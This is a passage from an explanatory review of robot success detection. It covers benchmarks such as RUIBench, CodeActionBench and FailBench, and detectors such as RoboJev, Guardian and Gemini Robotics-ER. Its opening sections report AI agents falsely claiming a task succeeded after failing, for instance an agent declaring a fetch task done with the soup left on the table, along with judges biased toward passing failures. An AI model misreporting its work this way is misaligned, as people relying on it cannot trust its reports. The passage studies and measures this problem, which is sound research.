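A model can also have a low rate in the last column and still make untrustworthy claims. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Opus 5 each claimed success after about a third of their failures. But Gemini had only 15 successes, so at least 56% of its success claims were false, about twice the share for Opus 5.

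### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two shares of false claims look like this for the leading agents:

| Benchmark and agent | Success rate | False claims among failures | False claims among success claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUIBench, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | 70.0% | 96 of 117 (82.1%) | 96 of 369 (26.0%) |
| RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 71.8% | 78 of 110 (70.9%) | 78 of 358 (21.8%) |
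| CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 73.3% | 3 of 20 (15.0%) | 3 of 57 (5.3%) |
| CodeActionBench, Opus 5 | 49.3% | 13 of 38 (34.2%) | 13 of 49 (26.5%) |
| CodeActionBench, Opus 5 in Claude Code | 45.3% | 11 of 41 (26.8%) | 11 of 41 (26.8%) |

The Claude models have almost the same values in the last column on both benchmarks, even though Opus 5.5 claimed success after a far larger share of its failures, because it also failed less often. If it had succeeded in only 45% of its attempts and claimed success at the same rates after successes and failures, about half of its claims would have been false.

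GPT-6 Astra allows a cleaner comparison because it used the same company's software on both benchmarks and succeeded at nearly the same rate. Its false claims were still four to five times as common on RUIBench by either measure. Its 20 failures on CodeActionBench are a small sample from only ten tasks, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Limits on time and tool calls explain part of the difference between the Claude results. CodeActionBench allows between 28 and 98 tool calls, depending on the task, and at least a minute of simulated time. RUIBench's limits mattered less, since both agents made a claim in more than 90% of attempts. If every failure without a claim on CodeActionBench had ended in a false claim, the rates would have risen to 63% and 71% for the two Opus 5 configurations, not far below RUIBench's 82.1%, but only to 30% for Astra.

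The form of the final report may matter more for Astra. RUIBench has one tool for declaring a task done and another for giving up, and using the first always counts as claiming success. An agent that thinks it has mostly finished might declare the task done and mention the fallen domino in its notes. On CodeActionBench, the same agent would also have to answer true or false, which might make it reconsider.

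But models with a separate tool for giving up do not always make false claims at a high rate. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, separate tools for finishing and giving up. The models controlled a simulated arm in ten tabletop tasks. In 1,400 failed attempts, they gave up 681 times and claimed the task was done 287 times (20.5%). The remaining attempts hit a limit. In one case, Opus 5.5 claimed it was done after putting a ketchup bottle in a basket and leaving the soup it was supposed to fetch on the table.

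(The simulator ended each attempt as a success as soon as the goal held, so a model could never make a true claim. Every "done" was false, and the share of false claims among success claims would be 100% for any model.)

This test differed from RUIBench in other ways that could have lowered the rate. Espinola and colleagues told the models to declare success only when the latest images clearly showed it. The tasks were also harder for the models, which succeeded 22.2% of the time. The arm typically moved only about two thirds of the distance a model requested, so many failures may have been obvious. The count of 287 covers all six models, with no separate figure for Astra.

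The kind of task could also help explain why the results of RUIBench and CodeActionBench differ. A broken rule in the Tower of Hanoi may not be visible in the final scene, while a bowl left on the table instead of the stack is easy to see. Hidden failures cannot account for most of RUIBench's false claims on the 23 tasks with a fresh judge, because the judge recognised most of those failures from the final images. They could account for more of the false claims on the tasks that Bai and colleagues left out.

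A mistaken verifier can also cause an accurate report of success to be counted as a false claim. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of success checks in simulators, uses "silent failure" for cases in which a robot fulfils the instruction but the check gives it no credit. Lyu and colleagues changed some of their checks to prevent this. For example, the original check for opening a laptop accepted only one arm, although the instruction allowed either. On RUIBench, such errors are unlikely to explain most of the false claims the judge reviewed, because the judge agreed with the verifier about them. Verifier errors might explain some of the 14 Claude Code claims and 9 Codex claims that the judge accepted as true.

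Running the same agents on RUIBench with CodeActionBench's true-or-false report would most directly test how much the form of the report contributes. Neither team did this, so the size of that contribution remains unknown.

### False claims without a vision problem

Agents also falsely claim success when they do not need to interpret images. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined coding agents that carry out tasks in personal apps, where the final state of a database shows whether they succeeded. Among agents that explicitly signal completion, 75.8% of failures were false success claims, a rate between RUIBench's two figures. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. A similar effect in robots would fit the lower rate on Espinola and colleagues' harder tasks but would not explain why Astra's results differed so much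 at almost equal success rates.

The household robot that Shaji and colleagues tested did not rely on vision either. The system took the positions of objects straight from the simulator, and tools for grasping and placing told the model in text whether each action had worked. Three of the four models still sometimes believed that they had succeeded after failing:

| Model | Putting objects in a cupboard | Swapping a mug and a cube | Belief after failed trials |
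|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 84 of 84 succeeded | 36 of 81 succeeded | Sometimes success |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 18 of 18 | 16 of 16 | No failures |
| Qwen3 Coder | 320 of 400 | 212 of 320 | Sometimes success |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 311 of 311 | 231 of 306 | Always success |

Swapping two objects requires a temporary place for one of them, and a model can lose track of where it put things. The swapping task always followed a successful cupboard task, and a model sometimes refused to start because it mistakenly treated the swap as already done. Shaji and colleagues counted a trial as a failure if the model still refused after ten requests.

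Claude 4 Sonnet never failed in these tests, so its results don't show how it would report a failure. Shaji and colleagues ran Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek V3.1 in compressed versions to fit them on local computers, and compression can make a model worse. All four models date from 2025.

A model can also misjudge what is in the scene before the robot moves. In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 older models household instructions and a text description of the scene, but changed one so that the two no longer matched. For instance, they removed a necessary object from the scene, added a nonexistent one to the instruction, or replaced some object names with synonyms. In the most extreme version, they replaced the whole scene with an unrelated one, so the task was impossible and the right response was to make no plan.

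In that version, on tasks from the household simulator VirtualHome, GPT-4o's plans mentioned 60.9% of the missing objects that the researchers checked for, compared with 40.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On simpler, more explicit tasks from another simulator, GPT-4o's plans mentioned 9.9% of the missing objects, and the other two models' plans mentioned none.

A plan could also avoid missing objects and still not make sense. When one model had to turn on a washing machine that was not there, it planned to turn on the shower. Chakraborty and colleagues studied only plans, so they did not test whether a robot would then report that the washing machine was running. Specific feedback helped. When they told the small model Llama-3-8B which objects in its plan did not exist, its rate for the impossible tasks fell from 66.5% to 25.4%.

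## From Inner Monologue to RoboJev: how a success detector is built

In RUIBench, GPT-6 Astra recognised most of the false success claims when Bai and colleagues showed it the final images in a fresh session. A success detector judges whether any given attempt succeeded. Developers can train one on recordings of robots or ask a general-purpose model to make the judgement. Trained detectors need recordings of failures, which are scarce, and how developers obtain them affects which failures the detectors recognise.

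### Verdicts for a planner that could not see

Early language-model planners for robots generated a series of steps on the assumption that each would work. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) instead added feedback after each step, in words because the planner took only text as input. A success detector judged whether the last movement had worked, and the system added the result to the planner's prompt so that the planner could repeat a missed grasp.

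In one experiment, a simulated arm rearranged blocks and bowls, with random errors added to its camera images and placements. Averaged over eight tasks with 50 attempts each, the planner succeeded 38% of the time when it received only a list of the objects present. Adding success verdicts raised this to 43%, although scripts supplied the verdicts, so the experiment did not test a learned detector. A running description of which parts of the goal were already in place raised it to 51%. A verdict on the last movement cannot tell the planner that a tower it built earlier has since fallen over, while a description of the goal can. (With the description, the planner also reasoned step by step, which may account for some of the gain.)

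### A yes-or-no question about video

A physical robot has no script that can read the true state of the table, so its detector has to work from camera images. Before 2023, learned detectors were often accurate only for the tasks and camera positions in their training data. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) tried to overcome this limit by starting from Flamingo, a VLM already trained on a wide range of images and text.

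Human raters watched each recording and marked the frame at which the task succeeded. The researchers cut the recordings into seven-second clips, kept eight frames from each, and paired every clip with a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The right answer was "yes" if the clip ended after the marked frame. They then fine-tuned (continued training) a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo on these examples, adjusting the layers that process images and leaving the language layers unchanged.

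To judge a whole attempt, the detector answered the question for each clip, and a rule combined the answers. For a physical robot arm, the first clip had to show failure and the last one success, so a task that was already done at the start did not count. In a simulated house, a "yes" for any clip was enough, so an agent that put the cactus in place and then knocked it over would still pass.

Du and colleagues found that their detector beat purpose-built ones when the wording of the task or the view of the scene differed from the training data. Videos of people doing everyday tasks were harder for it. The method also needed a lot of human labelling, with 546,887 training recordings from the simulated house alone.

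### What goes into RoboJev

RoboJev, which the independent researcher Josef Chen released in October 2026, answers the same kind of question. It receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, and the last frame from any other camera. Its prompt defines success as having completed the instruction by the end of the attempt, so an attempt counts as a failure if the robot places an object correctly and then drops it.

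Josef Chen started with JEV-27B-VL, an open model with 27 billion parameters that its developers had already adapted to make decisions, though not specifically about robots. Chen used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, in this case about 233 million, or less than 1% of the model. Chen left the part that processes images unchanged, the reverse of what Du and colleagues had done. Training took around five and a half hours on seven H100 processors.

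More than half of the 52,598 training recordings came from a large research collection called RBM-1M, and only 1,388 came from the benchmark for the SO-101 robot arm, on which RoboJev would get its best result. Robot owners had put another 10,216 online, mostly without usable labels, so GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol labeled these from four frames each. Josef Chen kept a recording only if both models put the probability of success at 0.9 or more, or both put it at 0.1 or less, and any verdict from Claude Opus 5.5 did not contradict theirs. This removes many wrong labels, but not the mistakes that all the models share. It probably also removes many of the hardest recordings, from which a detector might learn the most.

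He created further failures by cutting successful recordings short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. These examples counted for less in training because some would be wrongly labeled as failures. For instance, a shortened recording of a robot wiping a table might still show a clean table.

For each example, training minimised

$$\mathcal{L} = w \cdot \mathrm{CE}(y, q) + a \cdot D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_0 \,\|\, q)$$

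Here $y$ is the label, $q$ the tuned model's probabilities for success and failure, and $q_0$ the original model's. The cross-entropy term, CE, is small when $q$ agrees with the label, and $w$ sets how much the example counts. The second term measures how far $q$ has moved from $q_0$. The switch $a$ was 1 for the research collections and 0 for the community recordings and the SO-101 benchmark, so this term kept RoboJev's answers close to the original model's on the research data and had no effect on the rest.

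### From two scores to a probability

A language model produces text by giving every possible next token, a word or piece of a word, a score. RoboJev never writes an answer. It reads the scores of just two tokens, "false" ($z_0$) and "true" ($z_1$), and turns them into a probability of success:

$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0+b_0)/T} + e^{(z_1+b_1)/T}}$$

The offsets $b_0$ and $b_1$ are almost zero in the released version, so most of the calibration comes from the temperature $T$. If the score for "true" is 2 higher than the score for "false", the probability is 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and 0.90 at RoboJev's setting of 0.9. Temperatures below 1 move probabilities toward 0 or 1, while temperatures above 1 move them toward 0.5.

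Josef Chen chose the temperature by testing values from 0.25 to 5.20 on recordings with known outcomes that he had kept out of training. He took the value with the lowest negative log-likelihood, a penalty that becomes very large when a model gives a tiny probability to what happened. Changing the temperature makes all the probabilities more or less extreme together but doesn't change their order, so it can't correct a detector that scores a failed attempt above a successful one. With offsets this small, it also has practically no effect on which attempts score above 0.5.

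RoboJev judged two attempts at putting a ring on a peg, giving the successful one a 0.995 probability of success and the failed one 0.022. It takes about a quarter of a second to judge each attempt, partly because it doesn't write an explanation.

### Familiar and unfamiliar robots

*RoboJev* reports balanced accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 and also a ranking score, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, and no cut-off is involved. The original model received the same images and instructions as RoboJev:

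| Test | Attempts | Balanced accuracy, RoboJev | Balanced accuracy, original model | AUROC, RoboJev | AUROC, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, all tasks | 268 | 95.2% | 88.1% | 0.993 | 0.979 |
| SO-101 arm, two tasks kept out of training | 80 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 0.986 | 0.978 |
| Labs and robots kept out of training | 459 | 78.2% | 79.4% | 0.890 | 0.900 |

The 7-point gain on the SO-101 arm is clear, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 11.5 points. But the 268 attempts came from the same physical setting as some of the training recordings, and most were at tasks RoboJev had trained on. On the two new tasks, unclipping a cable and inserting a ring, its lead over the original model was only one attempt out of 80. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both reached 96.3% on those tasks with only four frames.

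On attempts from unfamiliar labs and robots, the original model ranked slightly better than RoboJev. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that training on 52,598 recordings improved RoboJev's judgments of unfamiliar robots. Training might have made them worse without the term that holds RoboJev close to the original model. On the same attempts, AUROC was 0.847 without that term and 0.890 with it, though Josef Chen trained each version only once.

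Calibration was also worse. To measure it, he sorted the attempts into ten groups by RoboJev's predicted probability and compared each group's average probability with its actual share of successes. The calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by group size, was 0.032 on the SO-101 arm and 0.148 on the unfamiliar labs and robots, where RoboJev's probabilities were often too low. A lower cut-off might therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, but choosing one would require labelled attempts from the new lab.

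Even these results may slightly overstate the detector's accuracy, because Josef Chen had looked at the test sets while developing it. The result of a third test also depends heavily on which recordings are counted. One person watched 200 community videos and could not tell in 65 of them whether the robot had succeeded. RoboJev got 126 of the remaining 135 right. In ordinary use, it would also return a probability for the 65 unclear videos.

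More frames seem to help. RoboJev's AUROC on the unfamiliar attempts was 0.776 when it was given only the final image from each camera. But ten frames can miss a brief event, such as a spill that the robot then covers with a plate.

### Guardian's made-up failures

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Letting a robot fail thousands of times is slow and can be dangerous, and somebody has to label the results. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) instead made failure examples from successful ones. Its detector, an 8-billion-parameter VLM, compares images from before and after a single step of a task. It also checks written plans, and the researchers created faulty ones by swapping, deleting or altering steps.

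In simulation, the team created failures by changing the robot's movements. They left the gripper open, moved it slightly off target, sent it to the wrong object, or had it put the right object in the wrong place, and the simulator worked out the physical result. They couldn't change the movements in recordings of real robots, and they considered image-editing models too unreliable to fake a different outcome. So they either kept the images and changed the instruction, for example by swapping a preposition, or kept the instruction and replaced the final image with the first one, so that the robot appeared to have achieved nothing.

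So none of the real images in Guardian's training for this task shows a robot failing. A changed instruction can teach the detector to check objects and places against the text, and a repeated image can teach it that two identical views mean failure. But after a real missed grasp, the views usually differ because the arm ends up elsewhere or the cup has moved a few centimetres. A detector could learn to treat any visible change as success. Pacaud and colleagues did not test for this shortcut.

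Guardian's results by type of failure would fit this, though they also have a simpler explanation. Guardian caught 96% of steps with no progress and 89% of imprecise grasps or pushes, but only 61% of cases in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. The simpler explanation is that such errors are often small and hard to see. In one example, Guardian recognised that a pot had moved to the right burner but missed that it was above the burner instead of below it. Overall, it recognised 91% of successful steps and 76% of failed ones. These figures come from four test sets. Two of them, with 2,000 of the 2,293 steps, contain failures generated by the same methods as the training data, so the rates for naturally occurring failures may differ.

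Pacaud and colleagues also trained the model on each kind of data separately. These are its accuracies on five test sets, averaged over plans and steps where a set has both:

| Training data | RLBench (simulated) | BridgeData V2 (real) | RoboFail (real) | UR5-Fail (real) | RoboVQA (real) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Simulated only | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
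| Real recordings only | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Training on one source mostly helped on new examples from that source. Simulated failures alone made the model worse on RoboVQA, and altered real recordings alone made it worse on UR5-Fail. Training on both improved every score, but the combined set also had more examples than either part, so the improvement may not be entirely due to variety.

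Guardian writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes some of its mistakes traceable. A person read 300 of these explanations and found that the answer always followed from the written analysis. When the answer was wrong, Guardian had usually described the images incorrectly (68% to 93% of errors, depending on the test set). As with RoboJev, training left the image encoder unchanged, which may have limited how much Guardian's perception could improve. Writing the explanations also increases the time per example from 0.7 to 4.3 seconds.

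As in *Inner Monologue*, the explanations can go back to the planner. Pacaud and colleagues ran a physical arm on three tasks, such as stacking cups, and let it retry up to three times when the detector reported a failure. In half of the attempts, a person interfered by moving or swapping an object:

| Detector | Successes without interference | Successes with interference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
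| Same VLM without training on failures | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

The untrained detector helped when something had gone wrong but otherwise did harm, presumably because it sometimes sent the robot back to repeat a finished step.

### Google's general-purpose models

A developer can also use a larger general model instead of a specialised detector. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model with no special training on robot failures, matched Guardian's accuracy of 0.77 on UR5-Fail's steps in Guardian's own tests, but did worse on the other two real-world benchmarks.

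Google's Gemini Robotics-ER ("embodied reasoning") models fall between these approaches. They are general VLMs with extra training on several robot skills, including success detection. The April 2026 version is based on Gemini 3.0 Flash, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*. The company's announcement, also titled *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026), reports separate tests of success detection with one camera and with several. In its chart, the new model outperforms both its predecessor, ER 1.5, and Gemini 3.0 Flash in both settings. In the announcement's example, the model uses several views to decide when a blue pen is in a black pen holder.

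The one-camera and multi-camera tests use different examples, so, as Graesser and Xu point out, comparing their scores does not show how much the extra cameras help. Guardian's experiments allow a closer comparison. Its accuracy on steps was 0.72 with a single view, 0.83 with several views as separate images, and only 0.74 with the same views tiled into one picture. The extra views therefore helped little unless the model received them at full detail.

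ER 2 followed in July 2026 and is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model now detects success from raw video instead of snapshots. Google again presents the scores in a chart, and it doesn't publish separate error rates for successes and failures for either model. Without those, a robot's owner cannot work out how many "success" verdicts are likely to be wrong, and a comparison with RoboJev's 95.2% or 78.2% would mean little. In both model cards, Google tells users not to rely on the models in safety-critical work.

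*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes ER 2 as the robot's planner, which also tracks progress until the task is done. ER 2's final verdict is therefore a judgment of its own work, and the RUIBench results give some reason to also ask a fresh session whether the task succeeded.

### A final verdict and a running estimate

RoboJev estimates the probability that a task is complete, not how much of it has been done. A robot that has wiped half a table should get a low score because the table is not clean, whereas a progress estimate would be about 50%. RoboJev can score an attempt repeatedly as the video grows, but each score still measures only whether the task is complete at that point. A progress estimate could help a planner detect that a step has stalled.

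ER 2 offers both kinds of judgment. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* describes "moment finding", in which the model returns the time a task was completed, or no time if it never was. In "progress classification", the model places the last frame of a video in one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100% complete. Hansen and Xu report 91.3% on moment finding, with a mean distance of 0.96 seconds from the right moment, and 57.4% on progress classification. Random guessing would score 20% on the latter if the five bands were equally common. Even perfect accuracy on progress classification would not establish whether a task succeeded, because the top band includes both finished and nearly finished tasks, and a charger resting 1.8 mm short of its socket could be placed there.

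Progress estimates have particular trouble with such small differences. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) showed models two images from a simulated kitchen task and asked which was further along. Gemini 3 chose correctly 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for this reached 93.6% on new attempts at the same eight tasks.

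They trained it on two kinds of image pair. In one, both images came from the same successful attempt, and the later image counted as further along. In the other, the images came from a successful and a failed attempt that had started from the same position. Both were taken at the same time step, and the image from the success counted as further along. Some early pairs of this kind are labeled this way even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Still, when the researchers trained only on successes, accuracy at telling successful attempts from failed ones fell by 26%.

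Sudhakar and colleagues used the critic to choose a robot's next movement. A video model predicted the result of each candidate movement, and the critic picked the one whose result seemed to show the most progress on the task. This raised average success on physical robots by 11%. Comparing images is enough to choose a movement, but the better of two images may still show a failure.

Josef Chen also tested RoboJev against Robometer-4B, a smaller model trained to estimate progress and compare attempts. On the unfamiliar labs and robots, Robometer-4B had an AUROC of 0.818, not far behind the leading models, but its balanced accuracy at the 0.5 cut-off was only 59.8%. It often scored the better of two attempts higher, but 0.5 was evidently the wrong cut-off for separating success from failure.

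## FailBench: success detectors tested on robots they were not built for

RoboJev was much less accurate on unfamiliar labs and robots than on the SO-101 arm. Few developers check for such a drop, because they usually test a success detector on recordings from a single project, often their own. In September 2026, Navasardyan and colleagues released FailBench, which tests 13 detectors on recordings from 14 public collections. The best detector, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. On assembly tasks, no detector scored above 0.60.

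### One question for fourteen collections

FailBench contains 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 failed. The attempts come from twelve collections of recordings of physical robots and two from simulators. Navasardyan and colleagues considered about 30 collections and kept those that recorded complete attempts at a task, came with outcome labels, and added a robot, a task or a kind of failure that the others lacked. They kept the original researchers' labels, but checked about a quarter of the recordings by hand and replaced any whose label looked wrong or ambiguous.

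Three quarters of the failures happened while a motion policy or a person operating the arm was trying to succeed. Most of the others are deliberate mistakes or altered recordings of successes. Each detector received the instruction and the recording and had to decide whether the attempt succeeded. Models that could not take video got 32 evenly spaced frames.

The headline score is an average over collections, so one with 60 recordings counts as much as one with 300. (It leaves out a collection of 30 failures, because balanced accuracy also needs successes.)

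### Why a developer's own test can mislead

Recordings from one project share a robot, camera positions, a family of tasks and a definition of success. If the researchers made the failures themselves, a detector may learn to recognise traces of the method they used. Guardian, which was trained on failures made from successful attempts, scored 0.85 and 0.74 on the two collections that Pacaud and colleagues released, close to its published results. On the other eleven collections it averaged 0.60, while InternVL3-8B, the general model it was built from, averaged 0.64. On recordings of a robot moving items between bins, Guardian scored 0.50, no better than guessing.

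The mix of successes and failures in a test set can also make a detector look better than it is, as it did for RoboFAC-7B. In the test set for ViFailback-8B, another failure detector, 445 of the 500 attempts failed. Always answering "failure" would therefore be 89% accurate, close to the 90% published for the general model behind ViFailback-8B.

### General models against specialists

The panel included six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for general robot work, and five trained to judge robot attempts. The table gives each detector's average score, its base model's average where the researchers tested that model, and the detector's scores on two of the collections, one in which people staged grasping and positioning errors and one that shows assembly.

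| Detector | Type | Average | Its base model | Staged errors | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Specialist | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Specialist | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
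| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Specialist | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Specialist | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Specialist | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Every general model except the smallest scored higher than every specialist. Size cannot fully explain the gap, because Qwen3-VL-4B beat four specialists about twice its size.

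All five specialists also scored below their own base models, which Navasardyan and colleagues ran with the same prompt and images. Guardian and FailSense were effectively tied with theirs, trailing by 0.2 and 0.3 points, but the other three trailed by between 4 and 9 points. Some specialists did no better than their base models even on their developers' own recordings. RoboReward-8B and its base model both scored 0.71 on the RoboReward collection, and RoboFAC-7B scored 0.53 on the RoboFAC collection, compared with 0.68 for its base model.

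These specialists have at most 8 billion parameters, so the result does not rule out gains from training a larger model or using better data. *RoboJev* describes a model more than three times that size, but it only matched its base model on unfamiliar robots. Results on a related task are more encouraging for training. *FLORA* (2026) reports a trained reward model that found 53.3% of the steps at which a robot was failing, while no competing model found more than 11.7% and GPT-6 Astra found none. However, Astra ranked whole attempts on unfamiliar data better, scoring 82.3 to the trained model's 72.0.

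### Success that depends on contact

Detectors did best when they could tell the outcome from where an object had moved. In the bin-picking collection, 61 of the 67 failures were timeouts, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.89. In the errors that Navasardyan and colleagues inspected, detectors mostly noticed when a robot had handled the wrong object or one of the wrong colour, but mostly missed when the gripper closed on nothing, the grasp slipped, or the robot released an object in slightly the wrong place.

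The assembly recordings come from *REASSEMBLE* (2025), in which people steered a robot arm to pick up, insert, remove and place 17 objects on a standard test board. The 13 detectors averaged 0.52 on these recordings, and every one was close to guessing. A fully seated peg and one that has stopped just short may differ by a few dozen pixels in a picture of the whole workspace. Gemma did reach 0.61 in a later run with different settings, and with only 124 attempts, a score of 0.60 is uncertain by roughly 0.09 either way.

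More cameras did not always help. In one attempt to put grapes in a box, the gripper never closed. From one camera, the grapes appeared to be between its jaws, but two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and classified the attempt as a success.

Navasardyan and colleagues did not sort the attempts by whether success depended on contact, and they followed no fixed procedure when inspecting errors. The numerical evidence for the contact problem therefore comes largely from one collection, which may be hard for other reasons, such as its small parts and unfamiliar board. Detectors can also fail on cases that seem easy. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey by Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) of agents that write programs for robots, cites a test of the reward model Robometer. Robometer's ranking score (AUROC) was 0.81 overall but only 0.37 for telling successes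 from attempts with the wrong object, which means it usually scored the wrong-object attempt higher than the success.

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how the camera's view affects a model's judgment of success. A simulated arm had to put a red cube into a tray but never let go of it. In 160 images from a low camera, the arm held the cube above the tray's rim, and Qwen3.8-27B accepted none of them as successes. In another 160, from the same 40 scenes, the arm held the cube below the rim, which can hide the gap under the cube, and the model accepted 148. The model may have accepted these partly because the instruction said only to put the cube into the tray and did not mention releasing it.

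### A lean towards "success"

To find out why failed attempts were accepted as successes, Navasardyan and colleagues examined the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest model whose reasoning they could read. The reasoning often mentioned the problem, but the model passed the attempt anyway. For a toy left at the mouth of a drawer, the reasoning included the question "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" but no answer. The model classified a bolt as inserted when the robot had only carried it to the hole and turned it halfway. When a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that the model passes an attempt unless there is proof that it failed.

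The published scores suggest that Gemma rejects successes more often than it accepts failures. RoboFAC-7B answers "failure" to almost everything, so nearly all its errors are rejected successes. The overlap between its errors and another detector's can therefore be used to estimate how many successes the other detector rejected. By this estimate, Gemma rejected about a third of the successes and accepted about a sixth of the failures. Gemini 3 Flash accepted more than a third of the failures and rejected about 15% of the successes, so it leaned towards "success". On the collection that contains only failures, Gemini recognised 12 of 30 and Gemma 22, but in a later run they recognised 17 and 19.

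Li and colleagues also report that where researchers give the direction of a judge's errors, it is usually towards accepting failures. The judge in RoboTwin 2.0 passed 61 of 101 failed runs. The judge in Thea agreed with the true outcome at 93.3% of 90 checkpoints, and all its errors were accepted failures. Changing the prompt can reduce these errors but make a judge miss more successes. After researchers tuned the wording for one detector, the share of failures it accepted fell from 26.1% to zero, but it recognised only 68.8% of successes.

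Guan and colleagues separately asked five recent closed models whether the gripper was still holding the cube. A "yes" should count heavily against success. It did for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but GPT-6 Astra's answers had almost no relation to its verdicts. This fits the pattern in Gemma's reasoning, although the calculation measures only correlation, not how Astra reached its verdicts.

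Gemma's wrong answers also came with longer reasoning than its right ones, averaging 1,868 characters against 1,464. So the errors did not come from cutting the reasoning short on hard recordings. But a hard recording could cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer, so the comparison cannot show whether giving a model more time to reason would help or hurt. Like the examples above, it covers only Gemma.

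One way to counter this bias is to hide the task from the model while it watches the video. In *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a model first lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones. It then describes the video using this list, without seeing the instruction. Finally, in a new session, it reads the instruction and the description, writes down what success would look like, and scores the attempt's progress.

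They measured how well the final scores ranked good, mediocre and failed attempts, on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. Asking Gemini 3.7 Flash directly gave 0.486, and the full procedure gave 0.626. Writing down the success criterion without hiding the task gave 0.561, so about half of the gain did not depend on hiding the task. Without the list of objects, the result fell to 0.457 because the descriptions left out important details. The full procedure worked better still with the newest models, reaching 0.734 with Gemini 4 Argon and 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra. These figures do not measure the accuracy of yes-or-no verdicts.

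### Voting, cropping and a second look

The detectors tested in FailBench mostly made different mistakes. For each pair of detectors, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. This ratio averaged 0.28 over all 78 pairs. It was highest, at 0.82, for RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, which both rejected almost every attempt. The top three detectors had only 134 errors in common.

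A majority vote of the three best detectors helped only slightly, scoring 0.78 compared with 0.76 for the best one alone in the same comparison. The vote is wrong whenever at least two of the three detectors are, which the published overlaps imply happened on a little over a fifth of the attempts. On assembly, the vote scored 0.55. It also costs about three times as much as a single verdict.

Cropping helped slightly more. A model first received four frames and the instruction, and drew a rectangle around the region most likely to show whether the task had succeeded. The detector then judged only that part of each fixed camera's picture. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the average rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a statistically significant difference.

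About a third of the average gain came from a single simulated collection, where the score rose by 10.7 points. On assembly it rose from 0.567 to 0.591, and on the bin-picking recordings it fell by 4.5. (The latter contain only 13 successes, so a single changed verdict can move the score by almost 4 points.)

The crop seems to work by removing distractions. With Gemma as the detector, the full picture scored 0.768 and the crop 0.787. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle scored nearly as well as cropping, at 0.784, while enlarging the crop to the original picture size scored only 0.774. The quality of the rectangle matters too, since Gemma scored 0.775 with rectangles it drew itself.

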